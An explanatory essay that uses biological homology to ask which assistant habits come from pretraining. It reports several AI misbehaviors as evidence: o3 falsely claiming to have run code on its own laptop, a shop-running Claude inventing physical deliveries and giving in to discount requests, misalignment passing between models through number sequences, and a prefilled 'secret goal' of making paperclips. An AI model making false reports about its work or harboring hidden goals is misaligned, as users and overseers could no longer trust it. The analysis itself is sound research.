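# Homology and phylogenetic inertia as a model for behaviors that language models inherit from pretraining

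## How an assistant is trained, and the question biology suggests

Developers build AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude in two phases. First they train a large language model (a program that assigns probabilities to text) to predict a huge body of mostly human writing. Then they train it further with example answers and rewards until it behaves like an assistant. A habit of the finished assistant may come from either phase, and it is rarely possible to tell which from the habit alone. Biologists have long had a similar problem. An organism may have a trait because natural selection favors it now or because the organism's ancestors had it. Biologists use the concepts of homology (likeness through descent) and phylogenetic inertia (a trait's lag behind what selection now favors) to think about the difference.

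*Project Vend* describes how Anthropic let its model Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month. The assistant chose the stock, set prices and dealt with customers, who were Anthropic employees, over the messaging service Slack. On April 1, 2025 it told them that it would deliver products "in person", in a blue blazer and a red tie. This was puzzling because its written instructions stated that it was "a digital agent" and that people at a partner firm, Andon Labs, could do the physical work. When employees objected that a language model can't wear clothes, it tried to send a string of emails to Anthropic's security staff.

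Anthropic does not know what caused this. Reward seems a poor explanation, because it is hard to see why anyone would score an answer higher for mentioning a blazer. The blazer may instead come from the model's training text, which included an enormous amount of writing by and about people who promise to deliver things in person, and those people generally wear clothes.

### Pretraining and the base model

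Pretraining is the first phase and uses by far the most text. Barolo (2026), in *From Tokens to Agents*, writes that this text usually includes a large part of the public web, plus computer code, digitized books, academic papers and Wikipedia. In Dolma, one of the few collections published in full, web pages account for 85.3% of three trillion tokens. A token is a chunk of text, often a whole word and sometimes part of one. Lambert, in *Lecture 1*, a 2026 overview of language model training, puts the typical amount at 5 to 50 trillion tokens or more.

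Given the beginning of a document, the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Pretraining adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, so that the token that actually came next gets a higher probability. Only the match with the document counts, so if the next comment in a web forum was rude or wrong, the model is trained to predict that comment. To write text, the model picks a likely token, adds it to the end and predicts again.

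Pretraining produces a base model, which continues documents more than it answers questions. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, which went into print in July 2026, Lambert prompts the base model Llama 3.1 405B with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model supplies George W. Bush, then names the governor of Florida and a senator from Arizona, lists some dated items of government business, and ends up describing the calendar of the year 2009. The output resembles a certain kind of web page. Tülu 3 405B, an assistant that the Allen Institute for AI trained from the same base model, responds with two sentences saying that Bush was president and that he served from January 2001 to January 2009. The base model could already supply the fact before this further training, but in this example it did not show the habit of stating the fact and stopping.

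To continue a story plausibly, a model has to know facts and also keep track of what each character wants and believes. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) quote a short office story that the base model of Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed. Linda wants her former colleague David to recommend her for a job, but David has been trying to get the same job for months, and he gives her a lukewarm reference. Marks and colleagues call a character that a model has learned to simulate in this way a *persona*, whether the original was a real person, a fictional one or a robot in a film.

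One of those characters can be a helpful assistant. Before developers refined their later methods, they could get a rough assistant from a base model by showing it a transcript. Marks and colleagues describe an early version that placed fourteen sample conversations with a helpful assistant before the user's request and let the model write the next reply. A base model can therefore produce much assistant-like behavior before anyone has rewarded it.

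Recent pretraining data includes both human writing and text generated by models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 lists synthetic data from other models among the training material, along with public web text and private datasets. The public web also contains a lot of chatbot output. A recent base model may therefore have learned the manner of earlier assistants as well as that of people.

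### Demonstrations, comparisons and rewards

All training after this point is post-training. Developers now run it in many steps, and recipes differ, but Lambert groups the methods into three kinds: training on demonstrations, training on preferences, and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. *WildTrace* (2026), a study of how to detect what data a model has trained on, gives much the same list for current recipes. The methods differ in what they let the model copy and in what they score, and these differences matter more than the order of the steps when tracing where a behavior comes from.

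Demonstrations come first. Developers collect requests together with good answers, and train the model to predict those answers. The usual name is supervised fine-tuning. The arithmetic is that of pretraining, except that developers typically count only the tokens of the answer and treat the request as context. For a request $x$ and a demonstrated answer $y^\star$, the quantity that training pushes down is

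$$-\sum_{t} \log \pi_\theta(y^\star_t \mid x,\, y^\star_{<t})$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the probability that the model gives to each token of the answer, in view of the request and the tokens before it. A token to which the model gave a probability of one half costs it 0.69, and a token at one in a hundred costs 4.6. The model thus copies the demonstrator's wording, piece by piece, and its score depends on how closely it matches. A demonstrator who begins every answer with a compliment will teach the compliment as thoroughly as the content. The demonstrator need not be human, either. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026), a survey of the field, counts distillation, in which one model learns from the outputs of another, among the standard ingredients.

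Preference comparisons work on whole answers. A judge sees two replies to the same request and picks the better one. In Lambert's example the request is for a one-sentence explanation of why the sky is blue. One reply explains that air molecules scatter short blue wavelengths more than long ones, and the other says vaguely that light interacts with "the atmosphere and stuff". Many such verdicts go into training a reward model, a second model whose job is to give any answer a number. Its scores should predict the judge's choices according to the formula

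$$P(\text{A beats B}) = \sigma\big(r(A) - r(B)\big)$$

where $r$ is the score and $\sigma$ is a function that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal scores mean even odds, and a lead of two points means that A should win about 88% of the time. The judges were originally people, and Anthropic still engages crowd workers for preference selection, but Lambert notes that much of the feedback today comes from AI.

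In this scheme, the assistant learns which of two answers a judge would prefer, rather than copying an ideal answer. Anything that sways the judge can affect the score, including length and flattery. Direct preference optimization, a popular shortcut, skips the separate reward model and trains the assistant on the pairs, raising the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. It has the same objective, so behavior that it makes more common also counts as rewarded.

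Reinforcement learning uses the score in a loop, which Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) describe in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*. The model produces several responses to a prompt, each response gets a number for its quality, called the reward, and training adjusts the parameters so that responses with higher rewards become more likely. The reward can come from a reward model or from a mechanical check, such as whether a mathematical answer is correct. One common algorithm compares each response with the others in its group, so a mediocre answer becomes more likely when the rest are worse. Developers usually also penalize the model for moving far from where it started, through a term called the KL penalty.

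In reinforcement learning, the model practices on its own output instead of copying outside examples, so the reward can only act on what the model produces. Clay and colleagues tested the effect of this limit by rewarding models for saying a film line about life and a box of chocolates. Qwen2-7B, which had about a 3.5% chance of producing the line at the start, learned it after some forty steps without progress. Qwen3-1.7B started at about 0.5% and never learned it. When the researchers first trained the line out of a model, reward could not bring it back, because the model never said the line and so was never rewarded. This limit applies to all-or-nothing rewards. With partial credit for near misses, reinforcement learning can teach a model things that the base model would almost never have done. A toy task like this doesn't settle how large assistants behave, but it does show that a behavior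 the developers rewarded is often one the base model already had.

Lambert reports that reinforcement learning for DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model from early 2025, took 147,000 hours of processor time, about 5% of the 2.8 million hours used to pretrain the base model. That share has since grown, and in 2026 much of the work has gone into training models as agents that carry out long tasks in many steps. Lambert has defended the elicitation theory, his term for the view that post-training mainly draws out abilities the base model already has. One team raised a small model's average benchmark score from 35 to 48 by changing little except the post-training. But Lambert now thinks the theory will probably hold only for lighter post-training, not for the heavy post-training done at the leading companies. Anthropic's *The persona selection model* similarly questions whether heavily post-trained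 models will keep behaving like characters from human text. The likely source of a behavior may therefore depend on when the assistant was trained and who trained it.

### Why a trait arose and why it is still there

A trait is any feature of an organism that can vary, such as the shape of a bone or the pattern of a call. An ancestor is an earlier species from which a later species descends and inherits many traits. Natural selection is the process by which heritable traits become common over generations because they help organisms leave more offspring.

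Selection may explain why a trait first spread, why it is still there, or neither. Feathers may have begun as insulation, and selection reshaped them after birds began using them to fly. Insulation could therefore explain how feathers began but not why a swift's wing looks as it does.

Darwin warned against inferring a trait's origin from its present use. In the 1869 edition of *On the Origin of Species*, he discussed the sutures in young mammals' skulls, the seams between the bones, which other writers had explained as an adaptation for birth. Darwin agreed that sutures help with birth and might even be indispensable. But young birds and reptiles, which only have to get out of a broken egg, have them too. He inferred that sutures arose from the way skulls grow and that mammals later benefited from them. He was just as careful about the vulture's bare head, which looks like an adaptation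 for feeding on carrion, because the turkey, a clean feeder, also has a bare head.

In both cases Darwin looked for an animal that has the trait without the supposed need for it. For an assistant, the obvious comparison is the base model, which has had no post-training reward.

### Three sources of a behavior

In the analogy, the base model is the ancestor and the assistant is the descendant. *Selection* here means that reward makes some behaviors more frequent and others less frequent.

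An assistant's behavior can have three sources. It is *inherited* if the assistant shows it because the base model already had it or was disposed to it. It is *demonstrated* if the assistant copied it from example answers during post-training. It is *reinforced* if reward produced it, made it more frequent or maintained it. Demonstration is more like a young songbird learning its song from an adult, and has no close parallel in natural selection.

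A behavior can belong to more than one of these categories. The shop assistant gave discount codes to many people who asked, and gave some goods away. Anthropic speculates that training as a helpful assistant had made the model too willing to go along with requests, which would mean that training at least partly reinforced the habit. When an employee asked whether a 25% staff discount was wise when 99% of the customers were staff, the assistant began its reply with "You make an excellent point!" After more discussion, it announced the end of discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

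That opening compliment could have come from any of three stages of training. People often write such compliments to one another, so a base model will produce them. Someone writing an example answer for fine-tuning might well include one. Lambert lists sycophancy, telling users what they want to hear, among the known side effects of optimizing for preference scores. If all three stages contributed, removing one might change very little.

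A behavior can also start for one reason and persist for another. Anthropic trains Claude to respond warmly, but it also regards human-like behavior as the default that pretraining leaves behind. Warmth could therefore have begun as an inheritance from pretraining and owe its present strength to reward, much as feathers owe their present shape to flight. The blazer example looks like the opposite case, because the behavior appeared even though no reward seems to have favored it, but Darwin distrusted appearances of this kind.

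Does a distinction that biologists drew for populations of organisms that breed and die apply to a model that engineers adjust mathematically? If it does, what observation or experiment could show whether the model inherited a behavior from pretraining or learned it from demonstrations or reinforcement?

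## Homology: what counts as similarity by descent

A bat's wing and a whale's flipper contain the same set of bones: one in the upper arm, two in the forearm, then a wrist and fingers. Biologists call the two limbs homologous. By the modern definition, given in Brigandt's *Homology*, structures in two species are homologous if they derive from the same structure in the common ancestor. They need not look alike or do the same job. An assistant's habits might be homologous to those of its base model, or even to those of the people whose writing trained it, but that depends on what counts as an ancestor and as the same structure.

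The idea of homology is older than the theory of evolution. In France, Étienne Geoffroy Saint-Hilaire noticed that bones change shape from one species to the next but stay connected to the same neighboring bones, so an anatomist can identify a bone by its connections. Karl Ernst von Baer, an Estonian embryologist, instead compared how organs develop in the embryo. He argued that an insect's air tubes and a vertebrate's windpipe are different organs because they develop differently, even though both carry air. In 1843 the British anatomist Richard Owen defined a homologue as the "same organ in different animals under every variety of form and function" and an analogue as a part that does the same job as some part of another animal.

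Owen's definition doesn't mention ancestry. Darwin added the explanation that two animals have the same organ because both inherited it from a common ancestor. Brigandt points out that biologists after Darwin still identified homologies by position and embryonic development, and drew the family tree afterward. With language models, the ancestry is often known first. A developer knows which base model an assistant came from, and the hard part is finding out which behaviors the assistant inherited from that model.

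The opposite of homology is homoplasy, similarity that was not inherited from a shared source. The British zoologist Ray Lankester coined the term in 1870. In *Are Human Beings Part of the Rest of Nature?*, Lang, Sober and Strier (2002) distinguish three explanations for a trait shared by two species, one by homology and two by homoplasy. The species may have inherited it from a common ancestor, as humans and chimpanzees inherited the lack of a tail. They may have evolved it separately for the same reason, as sharks and dolphins evolved streamlined bodies that reduce drag in water. Or they may have evolved it separately for different reasons. An Arctic hare is white because predators have trouble seeing it against snow, while many cave fish are pale because selection stopped maintaining their pigment in the dark.

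Two assistants from different companies might both flatter their users for different reasons. Both may have picked up the habit in pretraining, from the same web pages. Or the judges at each company may have preferred flattering answers, and rewarding those answers produced the habit separately in each assistant. Or one company's judges may have preferred flattery, while the other company trained on example answers that happened to open with compliments. Nobody could tell from the flattery alone which explanation was right, and only a habit that both assistants picked up in pretraining would be a candidate for homology.

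### Wings, forelimbs and levels of description

Whether a bird's wing and a bat's wing are homologous depends on how one describes them. The last common ancestor of birds and bats, a four-legged animal that lived more than 300 million years ago, had forelimbs but could not fly. Birds and bats inherited their forelimbs from it and evolved wings separately, so the wings are homologous as forelimbs and homoplastic as wings.

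Assistants raise the same problem. Marks and colleagues describe asking Claude Haiku 4.5 whether 3 + 5 = 8. The model concluded in its written reasoning that this was correct, but then answered "No", reversed itself a line later and apologized for the confusion. This behavior surely comes from human writing if it is classed as an apology, but very little that people write resembles a double reversal over a simple sum. Marks and colleagues suspect that the model has a strong bias toward answering "No" to easy arithmetic questions, perhaps because they look like trick questions.

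A claim that a behavior is inherited therefore needs to specify how the behavior is described, because the answer can depend on the description. A broad enough description makes every behavior count as inherited, while a narrow enough one excludes almost all of them. For example, when the assistant introduces itself as an AI made by Anthropic, it is writing English because people do, but few people have ever introduced themselves that way.

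Biologists also look for homology at several levels, including genes, cells, tissues and organs, and Brigandt stresses that homology at one level need not imply homology at another. Two species can have a homologous organ that develops through different processes, or with genes that are not homologous. Homologous genes can also help build unrelated organs.

Behavior is another of these levels. In 1958 Konrad Lorenz, a founder of the study of animal behavior, pointed to the way birds scratch their heads. A dog scratches by bringing a hind leg forward past the foreleg. Many birds similarly lower a wing and reach the foot up over it, even though the folded wing wasn't in the way. Lorenz thought birds inherited this movement from four-legged ancestors. The needless detour supports his view because it is hard to explain without descent, whereas convenience alone could explain a direct reach.

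Some biologists wanted a definition based more on how bodies work. Günter Wagner proposed in 1989 that parts are homologous if they share developmental constraints, which come from the mechanisms that build the part and keep it recognizably the same. Brigandt explains that such definitions are meant to account for how the same unit reappears in each generation while its details change. Under Wagner's definition, homologous parts can even belong to the same animal, like the vertebrae of a spine. Because the genealogical definition depends on a part's ancestry rather than the mechanisms that build it, the two definitions can lead to different conclusions about language models.

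### From human writers to the base model

Things other than organisms can also be related by descent. Scholars draw family trees of manuscripts, because scribes copied one from another, and linguists draw them for languages. English *father* and German *Vater* descend from one older word, passed down only by children imitating the sounds they heard. Yax, Oudeyer and Palminteri (2024) mention in *PhyloLM* that researchers have also applied the methods of evolutionary biology to folk tales and craft objects.

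In this sense a base model can inherit from people. It continues a forum thread with "Great question!" because people on forums wrote that, and if they had written something else, the model would too. A copied manuscript depends on its source in the same way. But a scribe usually worked from one or two manuscripts, whereas a base model blends the writing of an enormous number of people, so it rarely makes sense to trace one of its habits to a particular person.

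Wagner's definition excludes this relation because no single mechanism produces both a person's compliment and the model's. The person's compliment comes from a nervous system, an upbringing and perhaps a wish to be liked, while the model's comes from parameters that training adjusted to predict tokens. Biologists accept some organs as homologous even though they develop differently, so a difference in mechanism doesn't always rule out homology. But in those cases an unbroken line of living organisms connects the two species, and the developmental process changed somewhere along that line, whereas only text connects a writer to a base model.

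The likeness is probably best treated as homology at the level of text. A model that writes like a frightened person has inherited the way frightened people write, but this leaves open whether anything inside the model corresponds to fear. Marks and colleagues expect that if developers left emotional expression alone during post-training, the assistant would simply mimic expressions common in pretraining. They similarly note that this would not make the expressions authentic.

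Some similarities between the text that people and models write arise independently. Marks and colleagues give the example of a document that begins to work out 347 × 28. No training text contains every such product, so a model has to learn some way of multiplying to predict how these documents continue. If the model writes 9,716, as a careful person would, it does so mainly because that is the correct answer. The model may have copied the layout of its working from people, but the matching answer is more like the streamlined bodies that sharks and dolphins evolved separately.

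### From base model to assistant

The relation between a base model and its assistant is much closer, because post-training starts from the base model's own parameters and changes them. A popular shortcut called LoRA, for low-rank adaptation, makes this easy to see. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, write the result for one of the model's tables of parameters as

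$$W = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

Here $W_0$ is the pretrained table, which LoRA freezes. $B$ and $A$ are two thin tables that the new training fills in, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the change. The rank $r$ limits how complicated the change can be. If $W_0$ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, a change of rank 8 has about 65,000 adjustable numbers, compared with nearly 17 million in $W_0$. Full fine-tuning drops this limit and adjusts all of $W_0$, but it also starts from the pretrained values, so Darwin's phrase "descent with modification" describes both methods almost literally.

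In one respect, an assistant inherits from its base model more directly than an animal does from its parents. An animal grows from a single cell and has to build its own organs. An assistant is the base model with alterations, so whatever post-training leaves alone carries over without being rebuilt. Wagner's definition should admit this relation too, since the two models share much of their machinery. Marks and colleagues cite findings that tools for identifying a base model's internal features usually still work on the assistant.

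But shared parameters do not make every behavior inherited, just as a bat's inherited arm does not make its flight inherited. Post-training may be able to build new abilities, though the evidence that Marks and colleagues collect is mixed. In one experiment, language models struggled to learn encryption schemes that were uncommon in their pretraining data. In another, small models trained on difficult chess puzzles seemed to learn the skill from scratch.

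### The forelimb comparison

In February 2026, Marks and colleagues explicitly drew the comparison with homology. They argue that post-training mostly selects and refines a character that the base model could already simulate, and they compare such personas to the forelimb bones of vertebrates. They write that evolution tends to adapt a useful structure when one is available and does not usually evolve a second version from scratch within the same organism. In the caption to a picture of vertebrate forelimbs, they liken the base model's personas to the forelimb of the common ancestor, and post-training to the evolution that modified it.

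Marks and colleagues' claim is mainly about the mechanism that lets a model pursue goals. Post-training consists almost entirely of conversations, and it favors answers that a helpful and knowledgeable person could plausibly have given. Adjusting a character that can already pursue goals is therefore a simple way to do well in post-training, and they think deep learning probably favors this over building a new goal-pursuing mechanism. Similarly, birds, bats and pterosaurs evolved flight separately, but all of them made wings out of the forelimbs they already had rather than growing an extra pair of limbs.

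Marks and colleagues don't claim that reuse is inevitable. Networks that start from random parameters have learned to play Go at a superhuman level without seeing any human games, so training can produce goal-directed behavior without a persona to draw on. Heavier post-training should make this more likely. Post-training grew substantially during 2025, but they did not have the impression that their account became a worse guide to how assistants behave.

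The comparison offers no test for whether a behavior of the assistant is the same as some behavior of the base model. It does not account for homoplasy, such as a human habit that reward would have produced anyway. Because it begins with the base model, it also leaves open whether the personas are homologous to the people they resemble.

The forelimb is an unusually tidy example because selection reshaped it so well for each new use, such as swimming with a flipper. The assistant in Anthropic's office shop claimed to be wearing a blazer and tie, which looks more like an inherited trait that later training never reshaped. Homology can explain where such a trait came from, but not why it persists.

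### From one model to another

Models also acquire behavior from other models' outputs. This resembles horizontal gene transfer, in which an organism picks up genes from one that is not its parent. Bacteria can acquire antibiotic resistance this way, sometimes from distant relatives. Models acquire behavior through text, which developers either choose for training or collect with the rest of the public web. Marks and colleagues suggest that a concept of an AI assistant may gradually build up from text about earlier assistants, and that later assistants then draw on it.

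As a result, whether a habit is inherited or reinforced can depend on how far back one looks. Suppose reward leads one assistant to use a certain phrase often. Users post its answers online, and the next base model learns the phrase from their posts. The new assistant inherits the habit from pretraining, although the habit exists only because a company rewarded it in a different model. If the developers had instead included the old assistant's answers in their fine-tuning examples, the habit would count as demonstrated.

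In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) found that traits can pass between models even through text that seems unrelated to them. They had a "teacher" model that preferred owls generate sequences of numbers, and a "student" model trained on those numbers came to prefer owls too. Misalignment, meaning behavior at odds with what developers intend, could pass in the same way. The version published in *Nature*, *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* (2026), reports this for students trained only on number sequences. According to Nature Asia (2026), students of a misaligned teacher produced harmful outputs even after the researchers had filtered out numbers with negative associations.

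For homology, the most interesting part is a condition on the effect. Cloud and colleagues reported that it occurred only when teacher and student shared the same base model. A short calculation shows why a common start should matter. Let $\theta_0$ be the parameters that both models begin with, and suppose that a little extra training has moved the teacher to $\theta_0 + \delta$. Let $J$ describe how the model's outputs on the number prompts respond to small changes in its parameters. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about $J\delta$. If the student takes one small training step toward the teacher's outputs, with squared error as the measure of distance, its parameters change by $\eta J^{\top}J\delta$, where $\eta$ is the step size. The overlap between this step and the teacher's own change is

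$$\delta \cdot \eta J^{\top} J \delta = \eta\,\lVert J\delta \rVert^2 \ge 0$$

The student's step therefore never points away from the change that produced the teacher, whatever the prompts are about. This isn't guaranteed for a student with different parameters, because the same adjustment would have a different effect in it. The calculation covers only one small step and doesn't show how much of the teacher's liking for owls the student acquires. It also doesn't directly cover a teacher that researchers have only instructed to love an animal, since its parameters haven't changed.

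Later accounts loosen the condition. According to Nature Asia, the effect occurs "mainly" when teacher and student are the same model. *Subliminal Learning*, a DAIR.AI Academy summary of the *Nature* paper, mentions a new result in which transfer occurred between models with different starting parameters. Those models were trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and are very different from language models.

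Nief and colleagues found the effect fragile even when the teacher and student started from the same model. They instructed a teacher to love a particular animal, had it continue lists of three-digit numbers, and discarded every continuation that contained anything else. They used LoRA to train students on 10,000 examples. When the animal was the wolf and the model was Qwen2.5-7B, the share of answers mentioning wolves rose from 8.9% to 50.4% at rank 32, but was 1.0% at rank 2 and 22.0% at rank 256. The effect disappeared with full fine-tuning.

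The effect also depended on the system prompt, the instructions given at the start of a conversation. The rank-32 student had trained with Qwen's default system prompt. When the researchers tested it with an empty one, it mentioned wolves in just 12.9% of its answers. Llama 3.1 did not show subliminal learning.

These results make it doubtful that subliminal learning passes much from one generation of large assistants to the next. They don't rule it out, because Cloud and colleagues saw the effect reliably in OpenAI's fine-tuning service, and OpenAI does not disclose how that service works. The traits tested were also simple. According to Nature Asia, the researchers cautioned that favorite animals and trees may be a poor guide to how more complex traits would pass.

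If the effect does depend on a shared start, interbreeding between closely related species would be a closer comparison than bacteria. Bacteria are a better comparison for habits that are visible in the text, such as a stock phrase, because any model can learn to predict those, whatever its parentage.

### Family trees and independent witnesses

If fine-tuned models resemble their ancestors, it should be possible to work out who is related to whom from outputs alone. Yax and colleagues did this with a measure from population genetics. They treated each model as a population, each prompt as a gene, and each possible next token as an allele, one of the variants that a gene can have. If $P_1(a \mid g)$ is the probability that the first model continues prompt $g$ with token $a$, the similarity of two models is

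$$S = \frac{\sum_{g}\sum_{a} P_1(a \mid g)\,P_2(a \mid g)}{\sqrt{\left(\sum_{g}\sum_{a} P_1(a \mid g)^2\right)\left(\sum_{g}\sum_{a} P_2(a \mid g)^2\right)}}$$

and the distance between them is $-\log S$. Take a single prompt with two possible continuations. If one model splits 90 to 10 between them and another splits 80 to 20, their similarity is 0.99 and their distance about 0.01. A third model that splits 10 to 90 is at a distance of about 1.5 from the first. Yax and colleagues found that 128 prompts with 32 samples each were enough for a good estimate, and a standard algorithm then turned the distances into a tree.

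They applied PhyloLM to 111 open models and 45 closed ones. For part of the Mistral family whose history they knew, the tree they reconstructed from five models had the right shape. Models that divide text into different tokens are hard to compare directly, so PhyloLM compares only the first four characters of their continuations. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) argue in *LLM DNA* that these characters may not reflect whole sentences, and they compared the meaning of full responses instead. They drew a tree of 305 models, and their comparisons uncovered undocumented relationships.

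Both methods measure overall resemblance, so they are better at finding a model's relatives than at explaining any one of its behaviors. The tree can also be misleading, because a tree-building algorithm produces a tree even when the real history includes a lot of copying between branches. The algorithm may place a model trained on another model's answers near that model, even if it inherited none of its parameters.

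Shared descent also limits what one can learn by counting models. When Yax and colleagues used their distances to predict benchmark scores, they held out a whole family at a time, because scores within a family can be highly correlated. Editors of old texts similarly treat a hundred manuscripts that all descend from one lost copy as a single piece of evidence for what the author wrote.

Suppose ten assistants give the same wrong date for a battle. If they all come from one base model, they may be repeating its error. If they come from ten base models, their agreement is slightly better evidence that the date is right, but still very weak, because the developers will have trained on much the same public web, and one mistaken page that many sites copied could explain all ten answers. The shared error is fairly good evidence of a common source, because there are many ways to get a date wrong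 and no obvious reason for separate models to settle on the same one. Shared flattery is much weaker evidence of a common source, since judges at any company might reward it.

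## Evidence that assistant behavior descends from pretraining

The forelimb comparison belongs to a broader account of AI assistants that Marks and colleagues call the persona selection model, in which a model learns many characters in pretraining and post-training selects and refines one. They do not present the idea as new. Andreas, Hubinger, Shanahan, Byrnes and the pseudonymous writers janus and nostalgebraist had all discussed it between 2022 and 2025. If the account is right, an assistant should have inherited many of its habits from characters the base model could already play. The evidence comes partly from odd details in what assistants write and partly from features inside the networks.

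### What the persona selection model claims

Marks and colleagues state the idea in terms of probabilities. A base model that reads the start of a conversation between a user and an assistant has to predict what the assistant will write. The assistant could be helpful, rude or manipulative, and pretraining gives the model a probability for each kind of character. Post-training examples then act as evidence about which character the assistant is. When developers train the model on an answer, characters who would plausibly have given that answer become more likely and the rest less likely.

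One experiment that Marks and colleagues cite trained a model to use archaic names for birds. The model then answered other questions as if it were the nineteenth century, and gave the number of US states as 38. An example with invented numbers shows how this could happen. Suppose the base model starts with odds of 1 to 99 that the writer is from the nineteenth century. A nineteenth-century writer uses the archaic name half the time, and a modern writer uses it once in a thousand times. One training example then multiplies the odds by 0.5/0.001 = 500, which makes the nineteenth century about five times as likely as the present. A second example raises the odds to about 2,500 to 1. Real training adjusts parameters a little at a time and doesn't carry out this calculation. Marks and colleagues also think it is somewhat too strong to treat fine-tuning as only such an update.

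Marks and colleagues also allow for new learning. No character in the pretraining text knows Anthropic's format for calling software tools, so Claude has to learn it in post-training. They also don't expect one consistent character, because the conversation provides further evidence about who is speaking. Sometimes the character disappears altogether. When a user's whole message to Claude Opus 4.5 was the word "prompt" in curly brackets, the model wrote many lines of Python, apparently because the message looked like part of a program. It is disputed whether the persona explains everything else an assistant does, and Marks and colleagues leave that question open.

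### Darwin's principle about useless traits

*Common Ancestry and Natural Selection in Darwin's Origin* (Sober, 2010) explains why the tailbones of humans and monkeys are good evidence of common ancestry, while the streamlined bodies of sharks and dolphins are not. We might expect selection to streamline any large animal that hunts in water, whatever its ancestry. But a tailbone is useless to a human, so selection gives no reason to expect one. Darwin made the point more generally, writing that adaptive traits are "almost valueless to the systematist", the biologist who works out how species are related.

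Sober and Steel (2015), in *Similarities as Evidence for Common Ancestry*, put the principle into mathematics. An observation favors one hypothesis over another if it is more probable under the first, and the ratio of the two probabilities measures how strongly. Suppose that a species has probability $p$ of having some trait. If two species have separate ancestors, the chance that both have the trait is $p^2$. If they split from a common ancestor very recently they will almost always match, so the chance is about $p$. The ratio is then

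$$\frac{P(\text{both have it} \mid \text{common ancestor})}{P(\text{both have it} \mid \text{separate ancestors})} \approx \frac{p}{p^2} = \frac{1}{p}$$

A trait with a probability of 1% gives a ratio of 100, while one with a probability of 90% gives about 1.1. Selection for a trait usually makes it more probable, so a match is less informative.

The assumption of a recent split isn't essential. In a simple model of steady selection for or against a trait, Sober and Steel show that a shared harmful trait is better evidence of common ancestry than a neutral one, and that a neutral trait is better evidence than a useful one. The genetic code is an exception, because nearly all living things use it for the same purpose and biologists still count it as strong evidence that life has a common origin. *Common Ancestry* (Sober, 2024) describes another adaptive similarity that is better evidence than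 a neutral one. The strength of the evidence depends on how probable the similarity would have been without shared descent, and a trait's uselessness is only a rough guide to that.

An assistant may have inherited a particular behavior from pretraining, or reward may have produced it. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that some odd detail has a probability of 0.05 if the assistant inherited it and 0.0005 if reward produced it. The ratio is 100, so someone who had thought reward ten times as likely as inheritance should now think inheritance ten times as likely as reward. Politeness might have a probability of 0.9 either way, which gives a ratio of 1 and no reason to change one's mind.

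### Ancestors, blazers, laptops and paperclips

When Marks and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 why humans crave sugar, it referred to "our ancestors", "our bodies" and "our biology". They suggest that the model writes this way because it draws on human characters when it simulates the assistant. This is probably the weakest of their examples. Popular writing about nutrition often uses "our", so a model could pick up the word along with the explanation, without representing the assistant as human. People who write example answers for fine-tuning would use it too. The wording may be decent evidence that the behavior did not come from reward, but it does little to show whether the model inherited it from pretraining or learned it from fine-tuning examples.

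The blue blazer from Anthropic's office shop is harder to put down to demonstrations, since few example answers would promise a delivery in a red tie. A general reward for sounding human is a more serious rival. Anthropic trains Claude to be warm and conversational, and since Claude 3 it has included a stage of "character training", according to RLHF Book's *An Introduction to Character Training*. Such training might make an assistant more likely to talk like a person in all sorts of situations, including ones where it shouldn't. It helps to split the probability of the slip in two:

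$$P(\text{blazer}) = P(\text{talks like a person}) \times P(\text{blazer} \mid \text{talks like a person})$$

Post-training may well have raised the first factor. The second looks inherited from pretraining, because a reward for warmth doesn't specify clothes. The blazer is therefore good evidence of where the assistant got the detail, but much weaker evidence of why it used it in a shop.

Marks and colleagues also cite Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), who found that o3, a reasoning model from OpenAI, sometimes claimed to have run code on its own MacBook Pro and to have made mistakes in doing so, such as miscopying a number that had wrapped onto a second line of the screen. An attentive judge would penalize a false report like this, and by Sober and Steel's ordering, a trait that selection works against is especially good evidence of descent. But judges sometimes miss false claims, and if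 they tended to prefer replies that explained an error, training could have rewarded o3 for offering excuses. The laptop detail would then have come from text written by programmers.

Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes expressed panic while playing Pokémon, and its reasoning appeared to get worse when it did. This may be a clearer case of inheritance from pretraining, because reward for playing well seems unlikely to favor panic that interferes with play.

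In the paperclip example, the researchers asked Claude Opus 4 what made it different from other AI assistants, and wrote the start of its private reasoning themselves: "I should be careful not to reveal my secret goal of". The model continued with "making paperclips". This is a stock goal for the AI in accounts of AI takeover, and Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that anything in Claude's post-training would have encouraged it. The ratio here is probably the largest of all, but it only concerns the choice of paperclips. The researchers' words already implied a secret goal, so the example doesn't show that Claude had one.

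People noticed these examples because they were strange, and none comes with a rate, so they can't show how much of an assistant's ordinary behavior it inherited. Assistants also make mistakes that people rarely make, such as stating that 9.11 is greater than 9.9 or miscounting the letter R in "strawberry". Marks and colleagues attribute these mistakes to the model's limited abilities, just as a novelist who doesn't know the boiling point of water may write a character who gets it wrong. This is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to test. If human-like slips count as signs of a persona and other slips count as poor simulation, we need an independent way to tell the two apart.

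The inference is stronger when researchers know exactly what they rewarded. In one experiment in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI researchers rewarded the reasoning model o3-mini for giving inaccurate advice. The model then brought up characters other than ChatGPT in its written reasoning on substantially more prompts than models rewarded for accurate advice did. These characters included a "bad boy persona", AntiGPT and DAN ("Do Anything Now"), a persona that people ask chatbots to adopt to get around their rules. A reward for inaccurate advice can't have taught the model these names, so the model must have learned them earlier, probably in pretraining. However, developers may also include such tricks in post-training data to teach models to resist them.

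### Reading features from a network

As a language model processes a token, each layer produces a list of numbers, often thousands of them, called activations. A single number rarely means much by itself, but particular combinations track recognizable things, such as sarcasm. Researchers call such a combination a feature and treat it as a direction in the space of possible activations.

A common tool for finding features is the sparse autoencoder. This is a second network that learns a large dictionary of directions and tries to rebuild each list of activations from just a few of them:

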